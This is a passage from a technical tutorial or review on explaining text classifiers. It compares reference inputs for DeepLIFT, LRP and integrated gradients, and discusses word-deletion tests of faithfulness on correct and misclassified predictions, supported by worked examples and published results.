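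If the inputs are word counts, zero means that the word is absent. In an embedding, the position of zero is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone subtracts 1 from every embedding number in the example and gives each filter a bias of +1 to compensate. The filters produce the same values as before, so the network's scores don't change. But the first number of "fails" is now 1, and the filter's value of 2 comes half from the word and half from the bias. LRP therefore gives "fails" a relevance of 2 instead of 4, and "engage" −0.5 instead of −1.5. These relevances match the second row of the table, because the new zero lies where (1, 1) used to be. DeepLIFT with a zero reference changes in the same way.

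Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) described this problem for images in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They shifted every input by a constant and adjusted the network's biases to cancel the shift. Several methods then gave different explanations, even though the network's outputs had not changed.

A reference that moves with the embeddings avoids the problem. If (1, 1) is the embedding of some token, the shift turns it into (0, 0), and DeepLIFT gives the same relevances before and after. This is a reason to use a token's embedding, or an average of embeddings, as the reference instead of zeros.

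### Integrated gradients

Most tests of references for text use a different method, integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. It distributes the same difference as DeepLIFT, but moves from the reference to the text in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(\bar x + \alpha\,(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\; d\alpha$$

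Here $x$ is the text's table of embeddings, $\bar x$ is the reference, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the text. For the unit $\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1)$, with an input of 3 and a reference of 0, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. The average gradient is $2/3$, so integrated gradients assigns the input a score of $3 \times 2/3 = 2$. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives 2, using only the two endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per input.

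The two methods can disagree when a network has several layers, because DeepLIFT calculates a ratio at each unit and then multiplies the ratios. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP can even give different relevances for two networks whose outputs are always equal. For example, these two formulas give the same result for all inputs that are zero or above:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2) \qquad\qquad \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

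At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule assigns the same scores in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second.

Results for integrated gradients are only indirect evidence about DeepLIFT, because the two methods may divide the total relevance differently among the words. A reference that favours one class does affect that total in the same way under both methods.

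### Checking that a reference is neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output for the reference is near zero. The relevances then add up to roughly the output for the text, and a reader can interpret them without thinking about the reference.

Their networks have outputs between 0 and 1. In a text classifier the class probabilities add up to one, so they can't all be near zero, and a bad reference can pass a check of the target class alone. The reference (0, 2) passes for the negative class, with a probability of 0.25 per cent, only because the network classifies it as a strongly positive review. Sundararajan and colleagues recognised this weakness. A slightly altered picture of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", but if it were used as the reference, the relevances might partly reflect the altered picture. They therefore also want the reference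 to contain no signal.

In another version of the test, a reference passes if the network gives every class equal probability. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) used this version in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, with a network that classifies mushrooms as poisonous or harmless. They found that the weights and ranks of the top features varied slightly with the choice of reference, under both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and they chose a reference with a nearly uniform output. Slight variation across 23 mushroom features is weak evidence of how much the choice matters for text, where each word is a vector of hundreds of numbers. In the three-word example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both pass this version of the test. Both give the words' relevance scores the same signs and order, but "fails" gets 4 points with one and 2 with the other.

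For a known error, the most important property of the reference is that it gives the predicted class and the true class the same score. The differences between each word's relevances for the two classes then add up to the text's margin, which is 1.5 in the example. With the reference (0, 2), they add up to 7.5 because that reference favours the positive class by 6 points.

A reference has to be as long as the text, and the model's output for it can depend on that length. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) measured a language model's output for references made of two special tokens: the mask token, which stands for a hidden word during training, and the padding token, which fills up short texts.

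| Reference made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Sinha Roy and Kundu don't say which model or class produced these numbers, but values above 1 can't be probabilities. If they are class scores and a text of 100 tokens scores 2.5, its relevances add up to 2.43 with the mask reference but only 1.38 with the padding reference. The mask token looks clearly better for texts of 25 tokens or more. At 10 tokens, a common length for a single sentence, even the mask reference's output is not close to zero.

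### Zeros, padding and special tokens

Zeros are the easiest reference to supply, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that they work well for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. This argument is weaker for classifiers like the newsgroup network, whose embeddings came from word2vec. Word2vec's training does not use the newsgroup topics, so a word with an embedding close to zero may still be important for the topic. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object more generally that using zeros assumes the zero vector carries no information.

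Padding marks positions without a word, so it seems a natural reference input. When a convolutional classifier is trained on padded short texts, its training data includes padding at the end of real texts, but never a text made only of padding. For language models, Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the padding token's embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu instead suspect that training has changed this embedding and so given it some meaning. Comparing the embedding before and after training would show which explanation is right for a particular model, but either one is a reason to avoid padding as the reference.

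The unknown-word token replaces words that are missing from the classifier's vocabulary. If such words occurred in training, the classifier has learned to handle the token in real texts, and it may also have learned to associate the token with a particular class. For example, if posts about medicine contain many rare drug names, the classifier could treat the token as evidence for medicine.

Enguehard recommends the mask token for models that have one. A language model such as BERT learns to fill in masked words of every kind, so the token's embedding should ideally be about equally close to every word. However, BERT's training masks only some of the words in a text, so a reference made entirely of masks is still unusual for the model. And fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a classification task, normally involves no masks. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the unknown-word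 token mostly worked better than the mask token in LIME, a method that estimates relevance by replacing random sets of words.

The average embedding lies in the middle of the embedding space and moves with the embeddings if they are all shifted. But it may not be near any actual word, and its position depends on whether common words count more than rare ones. Shrikumar and colleagues used a similar reference for DNA sequences, setting every position to the expected frequencies of the four letters, and report sensible results. The text studies here don't test an average embedding, so its merits for text classifiers are mostly theoretical.

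### References in the planted-shortcut tests

Bastings and colleagues tested several references with integrated gradients on classifiers that had learned to rely on planted words. Precision is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words. The table averages the published figures for class scores over three datasets and three kinds of planted pattern. The comparison includes the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM, which has no mask token.

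| Reference | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Padding token | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.84 | |
| Mask token | | 0.65 |

The choice of reference input made little difference on average for the LSTM, though zeros did slightly better than the others. For BERT, the mask token matched or beat zeros in all nine combinations. With a single planted word in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.99 with masks, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. Padding was also inconsistent. On SST-2's short sentences, it had the highest precision of the three for a single planted word (0.79), but only 0.14 for a pair of words whose order mattered.

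For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero reference had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations, whether it took 100 steps or 1,000. A likely reason is that BERT first applies layer normalisation to the embeddings, so shrinking them all to a tenth of their length barely changes the output. The gradient at that point on the path has the same direction as at the text and is ten times as large. Averaging such gradients gives a multiple of gradient times input, which ranks the words in the same order. The resulting scores then don't measure the difference between a text and no text.

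The mask token's advantage also depended on explaining the class score. When Bastings and colleagues explained the probability instead, average precision with the mask reference fell from 0.65 to between 0.43 and 0.46, depending on the number of steps.

These tests did not include DeepLIFT or LRP. The classifiers were also almost perfectly accurate on the test texts, so the results don't show how the references would perform on wrong predictions.

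### Direct results for DeepLIFT

Enguehard tested DeepLIFT with padding and mask references on three language models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The table reports comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's prediction changes when the 20 per cent of words with the highest relevance are masked. Higher values are better. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Dataset and model | DeepLIFT, padding | DeepLIFT, mask | Integrated gradients, padding | Integrated gradients, mask |
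|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.053 | 0.170 | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.405 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.005 | 0.117 | 0.186 | 0.534 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.169 | 0.441 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.117 | 0.302 |

The mask reference was better for both methods in every row and on a third dataset, Rotten Tomatoes. When DeepLIFT used a padding reference for DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, removing the words it ranked highest had practically no effect on the prediction.

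Enguehard also reports log-odds, another measure based on replacing important words, but it is less suitable for comparing references. Gradient times input has no reference to choose, yet its log-odds for BERT on SST-2 changed from −0.263 in the mask experiments to −0.454 in the padding experiments, probably because log-odds was computed by replacing words with whichever token served as the reference. By contrast, the comprehensiveness of gradient times input changed by less than 0.01 in all nine combinations of dataset and model, while DeepLIFT's changed by 0.015 to 0.12.

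The choice of reference also affects whether DeepLIFT improves on gradient times input here. With padding as the reference, DeepLIFT had lower comprehensiveness than gradient times input in all nine combinations. With masks, its comprehensiveness was higher for DistilBERT and RoBERTa but still lower for BERT.

Masks thus worked better than padding for DeepLIFT as well as for integrated gradients, but the choice of method mattered more. In all nine combinations, DeepLIFT with masks scored lower than integrated gradients with padding. This may be because DeepLIFT has no standard rule for the products in attention layers, and Enguehard doesn't specify one.

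Changing the reference can also produce improvements that researchers attribute to something else. Sinha Roy and Kundu changed the path of integrated gradients so that it passes near actual words, and also switched to a mask reference. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. Enguehard's result for ordinary integrated gradients was almost the same as the lower figure with a padding reference, at 0.251, but with a mask reference it was 0.445, higher than the new method. The samples differed for some datasets, but the same order holds for all six dataset-model pairs that the two papers share. The switch of reference could therefore explain the whole improvement.

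### Replacing one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, uses a separate reference for each word. It replaces only that word with a mask, so each reference resembles the partly masked texts BERT was trained on. The choice of token mattered less with this method. On IMDB, comprehensiveness for BERT was 0.364 with masks and 0.352 with padding, though for RoBERTa it fell from 0.404 to 0.291.

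The gradients add little here if the aim is a score per word. Enguehard notes that the relevances of the numbers in a word's embedding add up to the output for the full text minus the output with that word replaced. Before rescaling, the word's score is therefore the effect of masking it, which can be measured with one extra forward pass. DeepLIFT would give the same result, because every other word equals its reference and gets a relevance of zero. The word scores also no longer add up to the difference from any single reference. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing words, so it's likely to favour a method that scores words by that effect.

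### Averaging over several references

Shrikumar and colleagues also suggest computing relevances against several references. For each DNA sequence, they shuffled the letters several times, used each result as a reference and averaged the relevances. Shuffling keeps the proportions of the letters but destroys the patterns that the network has to detect.

A shuffled copy of the text is a less useful reference because the words carry most of the topic. A shuffled post about space still contains "orbit" and "launch", so its score for space may be nearly as high as the original's. The relevances then sum to nearly zero and mainly reflect the contribution of word order. A sample of other texts would give more varied references, but using real words in the reference makes DeepLIFT's max-pooling rule hard to justify.

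Averaging can also hide differences between references. With the references (1, 1) and (0, 2), the average relevance is +3 for "fails" and 0 for "engage". The zero makes "engage" look irrelevant, although it counted against the negative class with one reference and for it with the other. Anyone who averages over references should also report how much each word's relevance varied.

### Training a model to handle the reference

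De Cao and colleagues learn a reference vector instead of searching for one that happens to be neutral. They replace as many embeddings as possible with this single vector while keeping the model's output close to the original. This doesn't assume that the zero vector is neutral, but the learned vector comes from mixtures of real and replaced words, so it may not be neutral when it fills a whole text. The training also preserves the model's original predictions, including its mistakes.

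*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the model's training. It argues that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are unlike an ordinary model's training data, so the model's output for them reflects how it handles unfamiliar inputs rather than what the missing word contributed. The paper's language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked, so its training covers even fully masked texts.

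BERT was not trained this way, which may be why a reference made only of masks is imperfect. But Steerling-8B generates text, and its explanations measure the effect of masking tokens, so it provides no direct evidence about DeepLIFT on classifiers. Madsen and colleagues say that fine-tuning can apply the same idea with weaker guarantees. However, fine-tuning a text classifier on partly masked texts would produce a new classifier, which might not make the errors the developer wanted to explain.

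### A procedure for choosing and reporting a reference

The evidence supports starting with the mask token for BERT-like classifiers and with zeros for LSTMs. For convolutional classifiers, zeros are a reasonable default, mainly because they keep the max-pooling rule simple. GPT-style models usually have no mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or padding for them, but the poor results of both with BERT are a reason to check the choice carefully. In all these cases, the following steps reduce the risk that the reference determines the explanation:

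1. Build the reference at the same length as the text. Keep markers for the start and end of the text in place, as Sundararajan and colleagues did in a translation model.
2. Run the reference through the classifier and record every class score. For a known error, the scores of the predicted and the true class should be close to each other. If one is much higher, try another reference.
3. Compute the relevances and check that they add up to the text's score minus the reference's score. A large gap points to an operation that the program doesn't handle correctly.
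4. Repeat the calculation with a different kind of reference that also passes the second step.
5. Report both references, their class scores, and which words keep their sign and rank.

In the three-word example, the second step rules out the reference (0, 2), whose scores are −2 and 4. The references (0, 0) and (1, 1) both pass. With either one, "fails" is the strongest evidence for the negative class and "engage" is the only evidence against it, so a report can state both findings with some confidence. It should not claim that "fails" contributed exactly four points, because that number depends on the reference.

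Similar relevance scores from two reference inputs don't show that an explanation is faithful, because the same fault in the propagation rules can affect both calculations. But if a word's relevance changes sign between two references that both look neutral, the data don't support calling the word evidence for or against a class.

None of these comparisons of references reports results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Relevances may be more sensitive to the choice of reference when the prediction is wrong. In a misclassified text, the words that support the true class are outweighed by others, and their contributions may be small. A small contribution changes sign more easily when the reference changes, as happened with "engage". One could test this by computing relevances with two neutral references for every text in a test set and comparing how often words change sign in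 correctly classified and misclassified texts.

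## Testing relevance by deleting words

If a word's relevance reflects what the classifier did, deleting the word should change the classifier's output, and deleting the most relevant words should change it more than deleting words at random. A word deletion test checks this over a whole test set. It doesn't require anyone to judge which words ought to matter, so it comes closer to measuring faithfulness than plausibility. The test also works on wrong predictions, but the words must be deleted in a different order.

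### The procedure for correct and incorrect predictions

When a classifier is right, deleting the evidence for its answer should make it go wrong. When it is wrong, deleting the words that count most against the true class should help to put it right, and so should deleting the words that count most for the predicted class. This gives three tests:

| Texts at the start | Target class | Delete first | Sign of good relevances |
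|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | True, which is also the predicted class | Highest relevance | Accuracy falls fast from 100% |
| Misclassified | True | Lowest relevance | Accuracy rises fast from 0% |
| Misclassified | Predicted | Highest relevance | Accuracy rises fast from 0% |

The steps are the same in each case:

1. Classify the test set and separate the correct predictions from the errors.
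2. Compute each word's relevance once, on the full text.
3. Delete the first word in the chosen order, classify the text again, and record the accuracy over the whole group. Continue with the second word, the third and so on.
4. Repeat the deletions in random order several times and average the results.

The random runs are essential because accuracy on the correctly classified group starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, while accuracy on the misclassified group starts at zero and can only rise. Deleting any words therefore moves both curves in the direction that would be expected if a relevance method worked, and only the distance from the random curve is evidence for the method.

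Deleting a word can mean replacing its embedding with zeros or removing the word and closing the gap. Arras and colleagues tried both on film reviews in 2019 and got similar results.

### The test on the three-word review

The invented network misclassified "never fails engage" as negative, with scores of 2.5 for negative and 1 for positive. Of the three words, "fails" has the highest relevance for the predicted class (+4) and the lowest for the true class (−2), so both deletion tests for misclassified texts delete it first.

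Deleting "fails" lowers the negative score by 3, to −0.5, because "never" then has the maximum value, and raises the positive score by 1.5, to 2.5. The prediction changes to positive, which is correct. Deleting "never" changes nothing, and deleting "engage" makes the error worse, so deleting one of these three words at random corrects the prediction only one time in three.

LRP passes this test even though its relevances overstate both changes. The test uses only the ranking of the words by relevance, so relevances of 400 and −150 would give the same result as 4 and −1.5. It therefore can't show whether the size of a relevance is right or whether conservation is useful.

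The test can also count against relevances that describe the network accurately. If the review contained "fails" twice, only the first occurrence would get any relevance. Deleting it would change neither score, because the second would take its place.

### Newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues ran the first two tests in 2016 on their convolutional network, which sorts posts into twenty newsgroups. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero. The network was about 80 per cent accurate on the whole test set. If it was equally accurate on these posts, it misclassified roughly a thousand of them.

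On the correctly classified posts, deleting words in order of LRP relevance reduced accuracy fastest. Sensitivity analysis, which ranks words by the squared gradient, did worse than LRP but clearly better than random deletion. On the misclassified posts, LRP again did best, but sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. Its scores have no sign, so the words with the lowest scores hardly affect the output, and deleting them leaves the mistake in place. Random deletion sometimes removes a word that was causing the mistake.

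Gradient times input would give nearly the same word scores in this ReLU network, so the comparison is stronger evidence for signed relevances in general than for LRP's own rules.

Arras and colleagues usually explained the true class, as they did in both of these tests. In a longer study of the newsgroup task, they added a third test, in which they explained the predicted class of each misclassified post and deleted up to 50 of the words with the highest relevance for it. They used three networks, whose filters covered one, two or three words. Deleting words chosen by LRP raised accuracy more than deleting words chosen by sensitivity analysis or at random. This is direct evidence that LRP finds words that led the classifier to a wrong answer, as well as words that kept it from the right one.

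The third test is also stricter than it looks, because with twenty newsgroups, deleting words can move a post from one wrong class to another. Suppose the network assigned a post about graphics to medicine because of the word "radiation". If it reassigns the post to space once the word is deleted, LRP has correctly identified what led to "medicine", but the post still counts as an error. Counting how often the prediction changes at all would also help test whether the relevances explain the predicted class.

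### Film reviews

In 2017, Arras and colleagues repeated the two true-class tests on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes. They kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and replaced up to five word embeddings per sentence with zeros. The methods ranked in the same order as for newsgroup posts. LRP was best on both correctly and incorrectly classified sentences, and sensitivity analysis was worse than random on the incorrectly classified ones.

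LRP did slightly better when each bias kept its share of relevance than when that share was divided among the inputs to conserve the total exactly. This is weak evidence that exact conservation doesn't improve the ranking of words.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues used the same network and the same number of sentences to compare more methods, deleting one, two and three words per sentence. The network's accuracy was 46.3 per cent, so it probably misclassified about a thousand of the 1,849 sentences.

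One of the methods was occlusion, based either on the class score or on the probability:

$$R_t = s_k(x) - s_k(x_{\setminus t}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_t = p_k(x) - p_k(x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text with word $t$ replaced by zeros, and $k$ is the target class.

Arras and colleagues condensed the results into one number per method and group:

$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

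Each $\Delta$ is the average change in accuracy, and "occlusion" means probability-based occlusion. A method scores 0 if it does no better than random deletion and 100 if it does as well as occlusion.

| Method that ranks the words | Correct sentences | Misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
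| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

Contextual decomposition divides an LSTM's final hidden state into the part due to one word and the part due to the rest. The three LRP rules that give relevance to gates scored between −3 and 15 on correctly classified sentences and between −1 and 11 on misclassified ones, which is consistent with their failure on the arithmetic task.

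LRP, contextual decomposition and both versions of occlusion did about equally well on correctly classified sentences, since the differences at the top of the first column are small compared with the reported standard deviations of up to 16 points. For misclassified sentences, the standard deviations stay below 5 points, and LRP's lead over gradient times input and contextual decomposition is clearer. However, LRP still achieved only half as much as probability-based occlusion on these sentences.

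### Why LRP reached only half on errors

The two versions of occlusion differ only in whether they record the class score or the probability, so that choice must explain the 50-point gap between them on incorrect predictions. LRP also explained the class score and did about as well as score-based occlusion.

Much of LRP's shortfall on incorrect predictions therefore probably comes from the choice of score rather than the propagation rules. This is an inference, because Arras and colleagues did not test LRP on a score that takes the other classes into account.

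A variant of the three-word network shows how this could happen. Subtract 4 from the weight of the second feature in both class scores:

$$s_{\text{neg}} = 2h_1 - 5h_2 = -3.5 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{pos}} = -h_1 - 2h_2 = -5$$

The margin is still 1.5, so every probability is unchanged. We now apply the test for errors, with the positive class as the target.

| | fails | engage |
|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance for the positive score | −2 | −3 |
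| Occlusion, positive score | −1.5 | −2 |
| Occlusion, probability of positive | −0.77 | +0.17 |
| Probability of positive after deletion | 0.95 | 0.01 |

LRP and score-based occlusion both delete "engage" first because it lowers the positive score most. But "engage" lowers the negative score even more, so deleting it makes the error worse. Probability-based occlusion deletes "fails" first, which corrects the prediction. LRP's relevances are accurate for the positive score, which is the score they explain. Subtracting the relevances for the negative score would make LRP rank "fails" first too.

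In film reviews, a word like "dull" probably lowers the scores for both "positive" and "very positive". If the classifier labels a very positive review "positive", "dull" may have strongly negative relevance for the true class, but deleting it would raise both scores and might not change which is higher.

The problem seems to be smaller for correct predictions, where both versions of occlusion did about equally well. This is probably because the test then counts a change to any other class as a success. Lowering the predicted class's score is often enough to cause such a change, but correcting an error requires the true class to score highest.

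Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) came closest to testing contrast directly, in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*. They used 415 customer complaints that a convolutional network had correctly classified as about a bank account. They set selected embedding dimensions to zero for every word in a complaint, rather than deleting words. They chose the dimensions either by LRP relevance for the true class or by relevance for the true class minus relevance for a rival class. The table shows how the network classified the complaints after they had zeroed 150 dimensions.

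| Removed first | Still "bank account" | "Credit card" | "Credit reporting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance for "bank account" | 124 | 36 | 37 |
| Highest difference from "credit card" | 152 | 86 | 27 |
| Highest difference from "credit reporting" | 105 | 41 | 100 |

Subtracting the relevances for a rival class more than doubled the number of complaints reclassified as that class. To apply this to a known error, one would subtract each word's relevance for the true class from its relevance for the predicted class, then delete the words with the largest differences. Xiong and colleagues' result makes this procedure promising but doesn't show how well it corrects errors, because they worked with embedding dimensions and correct predictions.

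Even with contrast, LRP might not reach 100. Probability-based occlusion tests every single-word deletion to find which one helps the true class most, which practically gives it the best first word to delete. Arras and colleagues chose it as the top of their scale for this reason. A score of 100 therefore represents what deletion can achieve in this test rather than perfect faithfulness, since occlusion itself failed on their subtraction task.

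### Deletion disturbs more than one word

A classifier that reads short phrases doesn't treat words separately, so deleting one word also changes what its neighbours contribute. Xiong and colleagues give this as their reason for removing internal features instead of words. In a phrase such as "no stars", deleting "no" leaves "stars", which may now count towards the opposite class.

The newsgroup results fit the objection. On correctly classified posts, Arras and colleagues found that accuracy fell more steeply for networks whose filters covered two or three words than for the network that read one word at a time. They think this is probably because deleting a word makes the surrounding words harder for the wider filters to interpret. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from disrupting the phrase around the deleted word, rather than from losing the word itself.

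Removing embedding dimensions avoids gaps in the text, but it changes every word at once. It tests the relevance of a dimension, while a reader of highlighted words wants to know which words mattered. Deleting whole phrases would come closer to showing this, but the tester would have to decide where each phrase begins and ends.

Deletion also produces texts unlike those the classifier saw in training. Without "fails", the misclassified review reads "it never to engage us". Zhao and Aletras (2023) argue in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that the model is unlikely to reach its prediction for such a damaged text in the same way as for the original. The change in the output might then reflect how the model handles broken sentences.

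Comparison with random deletion removes only some of this effect. Random deletion also breaks sentences, but it often deletes words like "the" and "of", whose absence may disturb the classifier less than the absence of a main verb. A stricter comparison would delete random words of the same part of speech or of similar frequency. If LRP's advantage then shrank a lot, some of it would be due to the kind of word deleted.

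Deleting words can leave an odd sentence that the classifier responds to erratically. A correct prediction is then likely to become wrong, which looks like success for the relevance method. An error is much less likely to become correct by accident, since an arbitrary answer is right only one time in five with five classes and one time in twenty with twenty. A strong result on correct predictions is therefore weaker evidence for the method than a strong result on errors.

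### Where the classifier goes when evidence runs out

Deleting words only removes evidence, so whether a prediction changes also depends on which class the classifier chooses when little evidence is left.

Xiong and colleagues' results for Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses differ greatly between classes. Their network classified the reviews as positive or negative with a validation accuracy of 95 per cent. The table shows its accuracy after they removed the embedding dimensions with the highest relevance for the true class.

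| Dimensions removed | Positive reviews, random | Positive reviews, LRP | Negative reviews, random | Negative reviews, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.05 | 99.05 |
| 100 | 96.3 | 6.7 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| 150 | 92.7 | 2.1 | 92.35 | 95.65 |

LRP appears to work very well on positive reviews. On negative reviews, removing the dimensions it ranked most relevant had no more effect than removing random ones, and slightly less in the last two rows. LRP may work badly for negative reviews, or the network may classify a review as negative unless it detects clear praise, in which case removing evidence from a negative review is unlikely to change the prediction. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but classifying an empty text would help, because it shows which class the network predicts by default.

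If the network defaults to "negative" when words are deleted, deletion corrects a negative review misclassified as positive more easily than a positive review misclassified as negative, even if the relevances are equally good in both cases. A single accuracy curve for all errors hides this difference, so testers should report the two kinds of error separately.

The deletion test works well on toxic comments. In *Explaining Offensive Language Detection* (2020), Risch, Ruff and Krestel deleted words from Wikipedia discussion comments that a classifier had correctly labelled toxic. They tested several classifiers and explanation methods, including LRP on an LSTM. For every classifier, deleting four words was enough to change the predicted label to non-toxic for more than 80 per cent of the comments. Most of the toxic labels depended on a few swear words. Repeating the test on comments correctly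 labelled harmless would be almost pointless, because deleting words from a polite comment rarely makes it offensive.

### Comparing the two groups

LRP's scores of 97 on the initially correct sentences and 49 on the errors are on different scales, because random deletion sets the zero and probability-based occlusion sets the 100 separately for each group. The scores therefore don't show that LRP's explanations are half as good on errors. For example, if random deletion left accuracy at 85 per cent on the initially correct sentences and occlusion lowered it to 25, a score of 97 would mean that LRP lowered it to about 27. If random deletion raised accuracy to 20 per cent on the errors and occlusion raised it to 60, a score of 49 would mean that LRP raised it to about 40.

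These accuracies are invented, but they show that the score depends on how well occlusion does in each group. The score of 49 means that LRP improved on random deletion by about half as much as occlusion did. In the invented case, LRP is still twice as accurate as random deletion, and the score is not evidence that LRP fails to explain errors.

The margin between class scores also complicates the comparison. A classifier probably makes many of its mistakes on texts where two classes score almost equally, though none of these deletion studies reports the margins. Errors with small margins are easy to correct, so both random deletion and occlusion would do better on them. The gap between the two methods could widen or narrow, and LRP's score could rise or fall even if the quality of its relevances stayed the same. To control for margin, a tester could match each error with a correct prediction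 of about the same margin and compare only the matched texts.

Different classifiers are also hard to compare, because each has its own set of correct predictions. Risch and colleagues warn that it is misleading that a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, seemed to have the best explanations in their test. The LSTM also recognised toxic comments that contain no single toxic word, and predictions for these are harder to change by deleting a few words. They considered testing only the comments that every classifier got right, but that set was much smaller and contained mostly the easiest cases. Errors pose the same problem, since a better classifier makes fewer of them, probably on more difficult comments.

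Some apparent classifier errors are labelling errors. Risch and colleagues found inconsistent labels in their dataset, and in many comments that the classifiers had supposedly misclassified as toxic, the highlighted words were indeed toxic. Deleting these words would "correct" the prediction and improve the method's result, although the classifier had been right. Mislabelled texts end up in the error group, so a tester should read a sample of it before trusting the curve.

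In a deletion test, the true label only determines which class the deletions should lead to, and any other class could take its place. Using it therefore need not conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging explanations by the right answer. A useful control would choose a wrong class at random as the target for each error and delete the words with the lowest relevance for that class. If the predictions moved to it about as often as they moved to the true class in the original test, then LRP can find words that count against a class, but its success on errors doesn't depend on the target being the true class.

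### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Research on transformers mostly uses two related measures that record probabilities instead of accuracy. Both concern the predicted class $\hat y$, and both start from the rationale $\mathcal{R}$, the set of words with the highest relevance. Comprehensiveness, which Enguehard used to compare reference inputs, is the fall in probability without these words:

$$C = \max\big(0,\ p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus \mathcal{R}})\big)$$

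Sufficiency measures how well the probability holds up when only these words remain:

$$S = 1 - \max\big(0,\ p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \mathcal{R})\big)$$

In this form, which Zhao and Aletras use, higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the three-word review, the rationale for the negative class is "fails". Deleting it lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.82 to 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.77. Keeping only "fails" raises the probability to almost 1, so sufficiency is 1. The rationale scores very well on both measures even though the prediction it explains is wrong.

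A normalised version divides comprehensiveness by the fall in probability when the whole input is set to zero, which makes different models and tasks easier to compare. In the example, the network gives each class a probability of 0.5 for an input of zeros, a fall of 0.32. Normalised comprehensiveness is therefore $0.77 / 0.32 = 2.4$. It exceeds 1 because "engage" remains after the deletion and supports the other class. Deleting only some words can therefore lower the probability more than zeroing the whole input. This is especially likely for errors, where words that support another class are common.

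Neither measure uses the true label, so a researcher can compute both for every text and then split the results by whether the prediction was right. The comparison needs care because comprehensiveness can't exceed the original probability. A wrong prediction made with probability 0.4 can score at most 0.4, while a confident correct prediction can score nearly 1. If the classifier is less certain when it is wrong, plain comprehensiveness will be lower on errors even if the relevances are just as good.

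Both measures also treat all words in the rationale alike. If two methods choose "like" and "movie" as the top two words, they get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the relevance to "like". Zhao and Aletras therefore propose softer versions, which set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero at random. A more relevant word loses more of its numbers under soft comprehensiveness and keeps more of them under soft sufficiency, so the sizes of the relevances matter as well as their order. A word is certain to disappear entirely only if it has the maximum relevance under soft comprehensiveness or zero relevance under soft sufficiency. The share of numbers to remove has to lie between 0 and 1, so anyone applying the method to LRP must first convert its signed relevances to that range. A conversion that drops the sign would lose the distinction between evidence and counter-evidence.

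Zhao and Aletras compared the measures by checking how often each one gave a method's explanation a higher score than random word scores for the same text. They call this share diagnosticity. They used four classification tasks, three BERT-type models and five explanation methods, including DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros.

| Measure | Average of five methods | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.372 |
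| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.294 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.462 | 0.441 |

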